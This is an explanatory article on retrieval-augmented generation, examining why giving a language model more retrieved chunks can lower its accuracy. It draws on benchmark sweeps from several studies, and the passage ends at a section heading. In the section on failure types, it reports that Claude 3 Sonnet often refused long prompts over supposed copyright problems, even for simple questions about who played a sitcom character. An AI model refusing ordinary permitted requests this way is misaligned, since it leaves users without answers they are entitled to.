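# Why adding more retrieved chunks can lower the accuracy of retrieval-augmented language models

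## What does the number of retrieved chunks control?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives text fetched from a document collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's manuals or an archive of court rulings, before it answers a question. Without this text, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. RAG lets whoever runs the system correct or update the answers by changing the documents, without retraining the model. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

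Every retrieval-augmented language model has a setting, usually written k, for the number of retrieved chunks the model sees. A larger k makes the right chunk more likely to be among them, but experiments have found that accuracy often falls once k passes some value. For some years before those experiments, the better chance of including the right chunk seemed like enough reason to raise k.

### One question through the pipeline

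*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", which comes from a set of real Google searches. The Millennium Falcon is a spaceship in the *Star Wars* films, and the expected answer is Lando Calrissian.

Before it receives any questions, the system splits its documents into short pieces called chunks, or passages, which it stores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues split a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each, with no overlap. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chunk needs enough context to make sense, but a long chunk matches questions only vaguely and takes up room in the prompt.

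When the question arrives, a component called the retriever ranks all the chunks by how well they match it. The older way to do this is to count shared words. BM25, the standard formula, gives a chunk D the following score for a question made of the words q₁ to qₙ, in the version that *MultiReQA* (2020) sets out:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} IDF(q_i) \cdot \frac{f(q_i, D)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(q_i, D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{avgdl}\right)}$$

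In this formula, f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |D| is the chunk's length, and avgdl is the average chunk length. IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words. k₁ and b are adjustable constants, and k₁ is unrelated to k. As a result, "falcon" counts for much more than "before", a second "falcon" adds less than the first, and a match counts for less in a longer chunk.

Word counting can favor a passage that lacks the answer, as in the Falcon question. The passage with the answer tells how Solo won the ship from Calrissian at cards, but its opening contains neither "owned" nor "before". Another passage, from the article on Han Solo, begins with "Before" and tells how Solo and Chewbacca lost the ship to thieves. Going by the opening lines and article titles, the wrong passage shares more words with the question than the right one does.

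The newer way is to compare embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give questions similar vectors to the passages that answer them. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses vectors of 768 numbers and measures similarity by the dot product of the question's vector and the passage's. In the paper's example, an embedding can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the "villain" Sauron. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system computes all 21 million in advance and embeds only the question when it arrives.

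On Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, this retriever put at least one passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD (68.8% to 63.2%), where people wrote the questions while looking at the paragraph and so reused many of its words. Many current systems combine the two methods.

An optional reranker comes next. This slower model reads the question and one chunk together and gives the pair a new score. Because it needs the question, it can't run in advance, so it scores only the retriever's best candidates. The idea of following a wide search with a narrower one is much older than language models. Buckland and Gey (1994) analysed it for library databases in *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*. Oche and colleagues write that a typical system passes on three to five chunks after reranking.

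In the last step, reading, the system assembles a prompt and the language model, here called the reader, writes an answer. In Cuconasu and colleagues' experiments, the prompt consists of an instruction, then the k chunks, then the question. The instruction is to extract a short answer from the chunks, or to reply with a set phrase if none of them contains one.

### What the k places hold

For any question, the chunks in the collection fall into a few types, and Cuconasu and colleagues print an example of each for the Falcon question. The gold passage is the one annotators marked as containing the answer, here the story of the card game. Other Wikipedia passages may also give the answer, and these are called relevant but not gold.

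A distractor, or hard negative, looks relevant but does not support the right answer. The passage about the thieves is a distractor, and so is the one that says ownership of the Falcon has changed several times but, in the part printed, does not give the previous owner. In their experiments, Cuconasu and colleagues use the retriever's highest-ranked passages that lack the answer as distractors. A random passage has no connection to the question. Their examples include one on the poor sales of the novelist Richard Yates and one on the version history of Android.

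The reader answered "Han Solo" when the prompt contained the gold passage and two distractors. The paper also prints the prompt with the gold passage alone, and the reader gave the same answer, so this example doesn't show that the distractors caused the error. Determining what distractors do requires testing many questions and measuring what the retriever has delivered.

### Recall and precision

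The main measures of retrieval quality are recall@k and precision@k. Recall@k is the share of questions with relevant evidence somewhere in the top k chunks; some papers call it Hit@k or top-k accuracy. Precision@k is the share of the top k chunks that are relevant.

Suppose the retriever returns ten chunks for the Falcon question. The passage about the thieves ranks first, the one about the card game ranks second, and another passage naming Calrissian ranks seventh. The other seven are useless. For a single question, recall@k is either 0 or 1, so the table also shows the older library-science version of recall, the fraction of all relevant items found so far.

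| k | Recall@k | Fraction of the two relevant chunks found | Precision@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |

Recall in either version can only rise or stay the same as k grows, because a larger k adds chunks and removes none. Precision can also fall. In the table it rises, falls, and then holds steady. If we average these results with those for a second question whose relevant chunks are at ranks 1 and 4, precision declines steadily, with values of 0.50, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.20. Averaging over thousands of questions removes the fluctuations seen with a single question.

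If the first k chunks include R relevant ones and the next m include r, precision falls exactly when r/m is smaller than R/k, meaning that the new batch has a smaller share of relevant chunks than the earlier ones. This is usually true of later batches, because a good retriever puts the best matches first. Buckland and Gey show that some trade-off between precision and recall is unavoidable whenever a system consistently beats random selection. A retriever that picked chunks at random would avoid the trade-off, but its precision would be low from the start. If the collection holds only two relevant chunks, even a perfect retriever's precision@k cannot exceed 2/k.

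Each extra chunk adds less recall. With BM25 on Natural Questions, Cuconasu and colleagues found an answer-bearing passage in the top 1, 2, 4 and 10 for 29.7%, 41.1%, 52.4% and 66.6% of questions. The second chunk adds about 11 percentage points, while chunks five to ten add a little over 2 points each. Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever went from 78.4% at k = 20 to 85.4% at k = 100, which is less than a tenth of a point per chunk. A chunk at rank 60 hardly ever makes an unanswerable prompt answerable. Even if it is irrelevant, it is not a random passage, because it outranked nearly all of the other 21 million. Raising k therefore changes both the amount of text and the mix of passage types, which makes it hard to tell which of the two lowered accuracy.

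These figures somewhat overstate how well the retriever works. Researchers usually count a passage as relevant if it contains the answer string, but many passages contain "Lando Calrissian" without saying who owned the ship. Finding one relevant passage is also not enough when the evidence is spread across several documents. *Leave No Document Behind* (2024) scores recall as 1 only if the retrieved passages cover every document needed to answer the question. On its financial questions, the best result with 50 passages was 0.64.

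### The test sets and how researchers score answers

Five sets of questions come up again and again in this literature:

- Natural Questions: Google searches, with answers that annotators located in Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA: questions from trivia and quiz-league websites.
- PopQA: template questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, so that a model is unlikely to know the answers by heart.
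- HotpotQA: questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles.
- MuSiQue: questions that chain two to four steps, built so that a reader cannot easily skip one.

Exact match is the strictest way to score an answer. The scorer puts the text in lower case, strips articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and then checks whether the whole answer equals one on the accepted list. If the accepted answer is "Lando Calrissian", then "It was Lando Calrissian" fails. Cuconasu and colleagues only require that an accepted answer appear somewhere in the response, so that sentence passes, but so would the wrong answer "Han Solo, not Lando Calrissian". A bare "Lando" fails unless the list includes it. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses another language model, a calibrated GPT-4o, to judge answers. Because of these differences, a score of 45 in one paper and 60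 in another may describe equally good systems, so it is safer to compare how a score changes with k within one experiment.

### Why more passages looked like a safe bet

The early expectation was reasonable, and it helps to write it down. Let r(k) be recall@k, a the reader's accuracy when the evidence is in the prompt, and c its accuracy when it is not. Then

$$\text{accuracy}(k) = r(k)\,a + (1 - r(k))\,c$$

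Recall never falls as k grows, and accuracy must rise with recall, since a, the accuracy when the retrieved passages contain the answer, is surely larger than c, the accuracy when they don't. Lewis and colleagues measured c at 11.8% for their own system on Natural Questions. Those correct answers came from parametric knowledge or from passages that contain clues to the answer without stating it. For a reader that can only copy text from the passages, c is zero, and the case for a larger k looks even stronger.

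In the formula, a and c do not depend on k, which assumes that the reader can ignore a useless chunk with no loss of accuracy. Few people had reason to test this assumption while prompts were short. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier work on training models for RAG mostly used fewer than ten passages, and that the arrival of models with long prompts encouraged people to add many more.

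The experiments of 2020 mostly supported the optimists. Lewis and colleagues paired a retriever with BART, a text generator of 400 million parameters, and trained the two together. Their system never put two passages in front of the generator at once. It ran the generator on the question plus one passage, repeated this for each of the k passages, and combined the results. In the version called RAG-Sequence, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

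$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x)\; p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

where the first factor is the retriever's confidence in passage z and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. In effect it is a weighted vote. If the fiftieth passage has a weight of 0.001, the worst it can do is shift the result by 0.001.

RAG-Sequence's accuracy on Natural Questions rose steadily as it was given more passages at test time. RAG-Token combines the passages' predictions separately for each word piece, so it can draw the start of an answer from one passage and the end from another. Its accuracy peaked at ten passages. The *Appendices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* list 50 passages for RAG-Sequence and 15 for RAG-Token in the final question-answering tests. In those tests, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5 by exact match on Natural Questions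 and RAG-Token scored 44.1.

Stronger evidence came a few weeks later from *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020). Its design, Fusion-in-Decoder, uses T5, a model with an encoder that turns text into vectors and a decoder that writes the answer from them. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with the passage's title and the question. The system then joins the vectors of all the passages into one sequence, and the decoder draws on the whole sequence as it writes.

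Encoding each passage separately makes it practical to use many passages. The encoder compares every word piece with every other one in its input, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. A hundred passages of 250 word pieces need about 6 million comparisons if the encoder processes them one at a time, and 625 million if it processes them as a single text. Separate encoding also prevents passages from affecting how the encoder represents one another, so only the decoder can combine information from different passages.

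Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 100 raised exact match on validation questions by 6% for TriviaQA and 3.5% for Natural Questions, using the smaller model (220 million parameters). Izacard and Grave noted that most earlier models that copied their answers from the text seemed to perform best with 10 to 20 passages. They took the difference as evidence that models that generate answers are good at combining information from many passages.

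That was a fair reading in 2020, but few people now build the kind of system it was based on. Izacard and Grave trained their reader on each test set's own training questions, normally with the same number of passages it would be given at test time. A reader trained with 5 passages and tested with 100 scored 37.8 on Natural Questions, compared with 46.5 for one trained with 100. Training the first reader for another thousand steps with 100 passages raised its score to 45.0. In a typical RAG system today, a general-purpose chat model gets all k chunks as one continuous text, with no retriever weights on them, and usually has had no such training on the kind of questions it is given.

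## Does accuracy fall as more chunks are added?

In many systems, accuracy does fall as more chunks are added. When researchers change only the number of chunks, k, accuracy usually rises over the first few chunks, peaks, and then levels off or falls. The peak can come at one or two chunks or at more than a hundred. The fall after the peak ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to almost 40 points, and some of the smaller falls are probably noise.

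### Better retrieval, earlier peak

In October 2024, Jin and colleagues tested four language models on Natural Questions with increasing numbers of retrieved passages. The models were Gemma-7B-Chat, Gemma-2-9B-Chat, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct. Each model was tested separately with passages from BM25 and from e5, an embedding retriever. e5 performs much better on these questions, with a recall@40 of 0.90 compared with 0.73 for BM25. The maximum number of passages varied by model because the models accept prompts of different lengths.

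With passages from e5, every reader's accuracy rose at first and then either dropped sharply or flattened out. With passages from BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising, and any drops were slight. Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have held up best. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, published a month later, describes the same results as inconsistent gains for the two Gemma models and Mistral-Nemo, and consistent gains for Gemini.

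The retriever that found more of the evidence also had the worse decline in accuracy. Jin and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B to check whether precision could explain this. Precision fell as k rose for both retrievers, but e5 had the higher precision, so precision alone could not explain its worse decline. They concluded that the irrelevant passages a strong retriever picks are more misleading than those a weak one picks. That claim needs its own experiments, but part of the pattern follows from arithmetic.

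The optimistic formula for accuracy treated a, the reader's accuracy when the evidence is in the prompt, as a constant. Suppose instead that a can change with k, while c, the accuracy without the evidence, stays put. If a larger k moves recall from r to r′ and moves a to a′, accuracy changes by

$$(r' - r)(a' - c) \;-\; r\,(a - a')$$

The first term is the gain on questions whose evidence first appears in the added chunks, and the second is the loss on questions whose evidence had already been retrieved. With a strong retriever, r is large after the first few chunks and can grow little after that, so even a small drop in the reader model's accuracy outweighs the gain.

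The following estimates for Natural Questions assume that a starts at 60% and c is 10%, which are made-up but plausible values. Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever gained 7 points of recall between k = 20 and k = 100, so the eighty extra passages lower overall accuracy if they push a below about 56%. BM25 gained twice as much recall between k = 4 and k = 10, so the six extra passages lower overall accuracy only if they push a below about 49%. With the same sensitivity to irrelevant text, a reader's accuracy would therefore peak early with a good retriever and late, or not at all, with a poor one.

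Jin and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed below recall at every k, which they take as a sign that irrelevant passages mislead the reader. This gap is weak evidence, because a reader that answers only 70% of questions correctly when given just the gold passage will also score below recall. A fall in total accuracy is much stronger evidence, because it means that adding passages makes the reader lose more correct answers than it gains.

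*A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Killingback, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence on the retriever at much smaller values of k. It tests two readers small enough to run on a phone, SmolLM2 (135 million parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 billion), on Natural Questions with k from 1 to 5. With BM25, accuracy rose fairly steadily up to five passages. With ColBERT, a stronger retriever that stores many vectors per passage instead of one, accuracy peaked at around three passages and then declined gradually. The readers did best on one or two passages with the strongest retriever, the paper's own model, which uses one set of vectors both to search for a passage and to give the reader a compressed version of it.

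One comparison changes the retriever but keeps the same reader, the SmolLM2 version of the model. With passages retrieved by ColBERT, it answered 29.7% of Natural Questions correctly when given one passage and peaked at 33.3% with four. With passages it retrieved itself, it scored 34.3% with one, and adding more, up to five, did not raise its score. On TriviaQA, it scored highest with three of ColBERT's passages or two of its own.

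Killingback and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment. A perfect retriever would always rank the one relevant document first, so the first passage would supply everything the reader needs and each later passage could only add noise. With a weak retriever, the first passage often lacks the answer, so there is no answer yet for noise to obscure, and another passage is worth adding. The formula above expresses the same reasoning.

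Their model was trained with one to three passages per question, so a peak near three might only reflect the upper limit of its training range. Izacard and Grave's reader, for example, did badly with 100 passages when it had been trained with five. But the readers trained with one to three passages kept improving up to five when BM25 supplied the passages, so the training range can't fully explain the peak.

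### Recall rises while accuracy falls

The broadest comparison of language models is *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, published in November 2024 by Quinn Leng, Jacob Portes and colleagues at the software company Databricks. They tested 20 models on 139 questions about Databricks' own products (DocsQA), 150 about company financial filings (FinanceBench), and 534 from Natural Questions. One embedding model did all the retrieval. Each chunk was 512 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and shared half its text with the next. The researchers filled prompts of 2,000 to 125,000 tokens with as many top-ranked chunks as would fit, from one to about 250.

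The table below sets recall, as a simple average over the three question sets, beside the accuracy of four of the readers.

| Chunks | Prompt length (tokens) | Recall | GPT-4o | GPT-4 (0125 preview) | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.467 | 0.466 | 0.445 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.71 | 0.671 | 0.614 | 0.591 | **0.547** |
| 13 | 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.721 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.536 |
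| 29 | 16,000 | 0.85 | 0.752 | **0.664** | **0.623** | 0.523 |
| 61 | 32,000 | 0.91 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.594 | 0.485 |
| 125 | 64,000 | 0.95 | **0.769** | 0.585 | 0.587 | 0.383 |
| 189 | 96,000 | 0.97 | **0.769** | 0.505 | 0.516 | 0.296 |
| about 250 | 125,000 | 0.97 | 0.767 | 0.452 | 0.426 | 0.150 |

Recall and accuracy rose together for all four models up to five chunks. Beyond that, accuracy stopped rising with recall, first for the smallest model and then for the two larger ones. GPT-4 and both Llama models did worse with about 250 chunks than with one, even though the prompt now contained the evidence for nearly every question, compared with only half of them with a single chunk. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, but it rose by fewer than five points between 13 and 250 chunks, while recall rose by 17.

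This is clearest on Natural Questions, where recall had already reached 1.0 at 13 chunks, so extra chunks could add no new evidence. On FinanceBench, recall rose from 0.10 with one chunk to 0.49 with 13 and 0.92 with 189. Someone who tuned k on Natural Questions would therefore choose a small value and miss about half the evidence on FinanceBench.

Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower at their longest prompt than at their best one. For five of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the difference was under two points, which is too small to clearly count as a decline. For six it was more than 17 points. Three models peaked at five chunks, two at 13, six at 29, and the other eight at 61 or more. The score of the twentieth model, Llama 3 70B, kept rising up to 125,000 tokens, but the same paper lists the model's limit as 8,000, so those scores do not show how well it reads 250 chunks.

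The Databricks study describes the best performers, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, as improving consistently up to 100,000 tokens. That's roughly right, but both models' scores fell in the last step, from 96,000 to 125,000 tokens. o1-preview dropped from 0.824 to 0.763, and o1-mini from 0.778 to 0.704.

Only some of the failures behind these curves came from models picking the wrong fact from a crowded prompt. Asked who sang "Once Upon a Dream" at the end of *Maleficent*, for example, GPT-4 named Ariana Grande and John Legend instead of Lana Del Rey. Leng and colleagues sorted the failures on Natural Questions and found other kinds. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer long prompts because of supposed copyright problems, even when the question was who played a character in a sitcom. DBRX, Databricks' own model, tended to summarise the passages once the prompt exceeded 16,000 tokens.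 Mixtral sometimes printed the Chinese character for "dream" over and over.

Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell from 0.668 to 0.485 partly because it declined to answer more often, and Mixtral's fell partly because it breaks down on long input of any kind. Google's safety filters also blocked more of Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompts as they got longer. The scores exclude those prompts, so Gemini's flat curve covers only the questions that passed the filters. For a user, all of these problems are still harm from a larger k, but distractors don't account for all of the drop.

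### Shorter sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Most of the questions so far have short answers. *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Vladika and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on biomedical and encyclopedic questions that call for longer answers drawing on the whole prompt, using both BM25 and semantic search. Quality improved steadily up to 15 snippets and then stagnated or declined. A later peak makes sense because a tenth or twelfth passage is more useful for an answer that combines many facts than for one that is a single name.

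The next sweep peaks much earlier and then drops steeply. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) tested FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model from 2022, on 500 SQuAD questions with k from 2 to 5. The figures below are averages over eight configurations (four chunk sizes, each with and without reranking). Hit@k here means that at least one retrieved chunk came from the paragraph the question was written for, which is stricter than finding the answer string anywhere. F1 gives partial credit for the words an answer shares with the accepted one.

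| k | Hit@k | Answer present in the prompt | Exact match | F1 | Mean prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.455 | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.481 | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.367 | 0.426 | 470 |

Adding two chunks lowered F1 by more than 11 points, a surprisingly large drop for so little extra text. The likely cause is truncation rather than distraction. The system cuts every prompt off at 512 tokens, and the prompt puts the question after the passages. If the cut removes the end of the prompt, as it normally does, any prompt over the limit loses its question.

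The individual configurations fit truncation better than distraction. With chunks of 140 tokens, exact match rose from 0.260 at k = 4 to 0.454 at k = 5, and it's hard to see why a fifth chunk would make the first four less distracting. With chunks of 120 tokens, exact match fell from 0.496 at k = 3 to 0.196 at k = 5, although 82% of the k = 5 prompts contained the answer. Five chunks of 80 tokens fit with room to spare, and at that size the larger k scored higher. In runs where Muthyam randomly replaced about a fifth of the chunks with unrelated ones, F1 was 0.519 at k = 5 and 0.423 at k = 2. Muthyam lists both truncation and an overloaded reader model as possible explanations. The sweep is a useful warning that raising k can lower accuracy through truncation, but it is poor evidence that irrelevant passages confuse the reader model.

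The third 2026 sweep, by contrast, found barely visible declines. In *Generation-Augmented Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 646 specialist questions about catalytic materials and 1,294 about adjuvants, the substances that strengthen a vaccine's effect. The system fetched 30 candidates from a collection of scientific papers, reranked them, and passed the top 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 to the model. Because the reference answers are free-form, the scores measure how similar in meaning an answer is to the reference, from 0 to 100.

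| Questions and measure | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, BERTScore | 57.50 | 60.22 | **61.14** | 60.38 | 60.31 | 60.70 |
| Materials, StsScore | 61.29 | 81.61 | **82.31** | 81.98 | 81.88 | 82.17 |
| Adjuvants, BERTScore | 53.58 | 60.01 | 60.63 | **60.78** | 60.48 | 60.59 |
| Adjuvants, StsScore | 74.97 | 79.30 | 81.07 | **81.84** | 81.65 | 81.57 |

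Li and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a decline, with peaks at k = 3 for materials and k = 5 for adjuvants. They attribute the decline to distractors and competition within the prompt. But all scores after the peak are less than one point below it, and three of the four rows don't fall steadily. For materials, both measures recover about half the loss or more at k = 9. The first passage raised the materials StsScore by 20 points, and each larger k moved it by less than one. These results look more like a plateau. Similarity scores can also miss real errors, since an answer with one wrong number may still closely resemble the reference.

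### How far to trust the curves

In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) set out to reproduce earlier findings on the order and number of documents in a RAG prompt, because those findings had been inconsistent across models, test sets and scoring methods. Much of the inconsistency came from the choice of questions. Small sets could hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. By drawing many subsets of different sizes, they worked out how many questions are needed for a trend to become stable. They also re-examined a recent industry study and found discrepancies, which they traced to evaluation choices such as using too few questions and relying on language models as judges.

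Their result about small question sets concerns document order, but the same statistics apply to the number of chunks, k. Suppose that raising k on a set of 500 questions turns 60 wrong answers into right ones and 75 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 3 points. The standard error of that change is roughly the square root of 135, divided by 500, or 2.3 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. If raising k instead corrects 30 answers and makes 80 wrong, accuracy falls by 10 points with a standard error of about 2, and chance is very unlikely to explain the fall.

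By this standard, the large drops in the Databricks study, 20 points for Llama 3.1 405B and 40 for Llama 3.1 8B, are too big to plausibly result from which 823 questions were drawn. The small differences could be due to chance. On DocsQA alone, which has 139 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way. We can't tell whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet really peaked at 61 chunks (0.748) rather than at 125 (0.741).

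Noise can also make accuracy appear to peak before the largest k. Suppose a reader model's true accuracy is the same at eight values of k, and each measurement has a little independent noise. The highest score will fall somewhere other than the largest k seven times out of eight, which looks like a peak followed by a decline. With five values of k, as in Li and colleagues' tables, this happens four times out of five. A peak at a middle k is therefore almost no evidence that accuracy falls, unless the drop afterwards is larger than the noise.

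Few of these sweeps report how large the noise is. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) shows a simple way to do it. The paper varies k, the number of chunks that GPT-4o-mini receives on a test of long-term memory, and compares each k with the default of 15. It reports a 95% confidence interval for each difference, using a paired bootstrap. This method redraws the questions at random many times, with repeats allowed, and records how much the difference varies.

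Grading errors by automated judges are a less obvious concern. The GPT-4o judge in the Databricks study agreed with human graders on 88% of answers. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. If a judge errs equally often at every k, its errors make real declines look smaller but don't create false ones. Errors that depend on k could create a false decline. This might happen if reader models write longer or more hedged answers when given more text.

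One graded example shows how this might happen. When asked whether a Databricks feature called auto optimize works on streaming tables, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly said yes and explained why, but the answer was marked as a failure because it did not mention that the feature has two components. Grading that is this strict about completeness measures an answer's style as well as its truth, and a longer prompt may well change the style.

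Gabín and colleagues found that the effects of context size and document order depend strongly on the quality of the retriever and the choice of model, and that conclusions from idealised setups do not always hold in real pipelines. The sweeps described here used real retrievers, but often on small document collections. The Databricks version of Natural Questions had 7,369 documents, and Muthyam's collection had about 21,000 paragraphs. Killingback and colleagues cut Wikipedia's 21 million passages to about 840,000 for Natural Questions by keeping only those that at least one of four retrievers had ranked in its top 100 for some question. In a small collection, there are fewer competing passages, so recall levels off at a smaller k. By the arithmetic above, accuracy should also peak at a smaller k than it would for a company with millions of documents.

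The evidence also covers a limited set of reader models. The large declines come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the three sweeps from 2026 used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Some current models seem to lose much less accuracy when given a few surplus pages. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on images of pages from long documents. When the three retrieved pages included all the gold pages, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower.

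## When do more chunks keep helping?

Retrieving more chunks keeps raising accuracy as long as the added chunks help the model answer more questions correctly than they cause it to get wrong. The point where this stops depends on the model, the kind of question, and how researchers measure success, because the same increase in chunks can produce more correct answers but fewer correct citations.

### Readers that peak and readers that level off

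*RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models with 1 to 50 retrieved passages on questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, a biomedical set. With ColBERT as the retriever, GPT-3.5 and two of Google's FLAN models (11 and 20 billion parameters) improved and then levelled off, usually scoring best with ten or more passages. On the biomedical questions, however, the FLAN models did best with one passage and stayed roughly level after that. Claude Haiku and the four Llama models (two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3) peaked at fewer than five passages and then declined steadily.

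Context length does not explain the split. Claude Haiku accepts 200,000 tokens, the most of the eight models, and did best with one passage or none. The FLAN models accept only 2,000, and their plateau may be a result of that limit, because Hsia and colleagues cut each prompt to fit, so a larger k changes nothing once the prompt is full. But they also cut Llama 2's prompts from 4,000 tokens to 2,000, and its scores on the Wikipedia questions hardly changed, so a short prompt is not enough to make a declining reader level off. GPT-3.5 also levelled off, even though it accepts 16,000 tokens.

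The scoring may have widened the gap between the two groups. Hsia and colleagues limited every answer to 10 tokens and scored it by the words it shared with the reference answer. A chat model that opens with "Based on the provided context" uses up much of that limit before it starts to answer, and some models may do this more often as the prompt grows. Claude Haiku and Llama 3 70B also began to produce gibberish on the biomedical questions as passages were added, and distractors cannot be the cause because this happened even when every passage was gold.

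On questions whose evidence was already in the prompt, every reader got worse as k grew, including GPT-3.5 and the FLAN models, but some fell further than others. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 and FLAN stayed above the scores they got with no passages, while Claude Haiku fell below its own within five passages. A level accuracy curve therefore means that useless chunks still hurt the reader, but gains from new evidence roughly cancel the losses on questions whose evidence was already in the prompt. Once recall stops growing, such a reader's accuracy should start to decline as well.

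FLAN also did better on Natural Questions when the gold passage was missing but the top five passages included other paragraphs from the right Wikipedia article. It answered 20% of these questions correctly, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5, 8% for Llama 2, 4% for Llama 3 and 3% for Claude Haiku. Some of those paragraphs may contain the answer even though the annotators didn't mark them. Either way, a reader that can work from partial clues benefits from some chunks that count as irrelevant.

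### Current models

All eight of those readers date from 2024 or earlier. Among newer models in *VELD-QA*, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points from surplus pages when every gold page was retrieved. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost even more, at 25.9 points. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

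This weakness seems specific to the Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 were also given pages chosen by ColQwen2, the retriever used for Gemini, but they lost only 4.7 and 3.9 points over all questions, including those with missing evidence. The retrievers could still explain part of the contrast, because the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra were given pages chosen by ColPali, a somewhat weaker retriever whose wrong pages may mislead less.

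Three pages is a small value of k. The same paper also reports results when each model went through the whole document, which averages 102 pages for the table and layout questions. The table gives percent accuracy over all 1,452 test questions, and the last column is calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Gold pages only | Top 3 pages | All pages | All pages minus top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
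| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 | +4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 | +4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 | −3.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 | −5.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 | −8.8 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 | −13.3 |

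Reading the whole document instead of the top three pages clearly helped only the three strongest models. They gained 5 to 8 points on documents of up to 100 pages and 1.6 to 3.5 points on longer ones, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11.5 points. A model's score on the gold pages alone poorly predicts how extra pages will affect its score. MUSE Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, matches Gemini 2.5 Pro when both are given only the gold pages, but it lost about four times as much when it read the whole document instead of three pages.

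However, the models processed documents longer than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings, so none of them received a hundred pages at once. The gains are good evidence that a strong model benefits from getting more of the document, but weaker evidence that it would benefit from a single very long prompt.

Reader models split in a similar way in a test that used text instead of page images. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* includes the benchmark MEME, which has 1,188 questions about long conversations in which facts change. The paper compares giving a model the 15 best chunks with giving it the entire conversation. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 39.3% with the chunks and 29.3% with the entire conversation. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 43.2% to 63.2%.

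Most of DeepSeek's gain came from a few kinds of question. On "cascade" questions, where a change to one fact alters another, it scored 3.7% with 15 chunks and 48.2% with everything. The message that links the two facts may look nothing like the question, so a retriever may not rank it highly. GPT-4o-mini scored about 4% on these questions either way. More text helped only where the task needed scattered evidence and the model could combine it.

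### Questions that need many pieces of evidence

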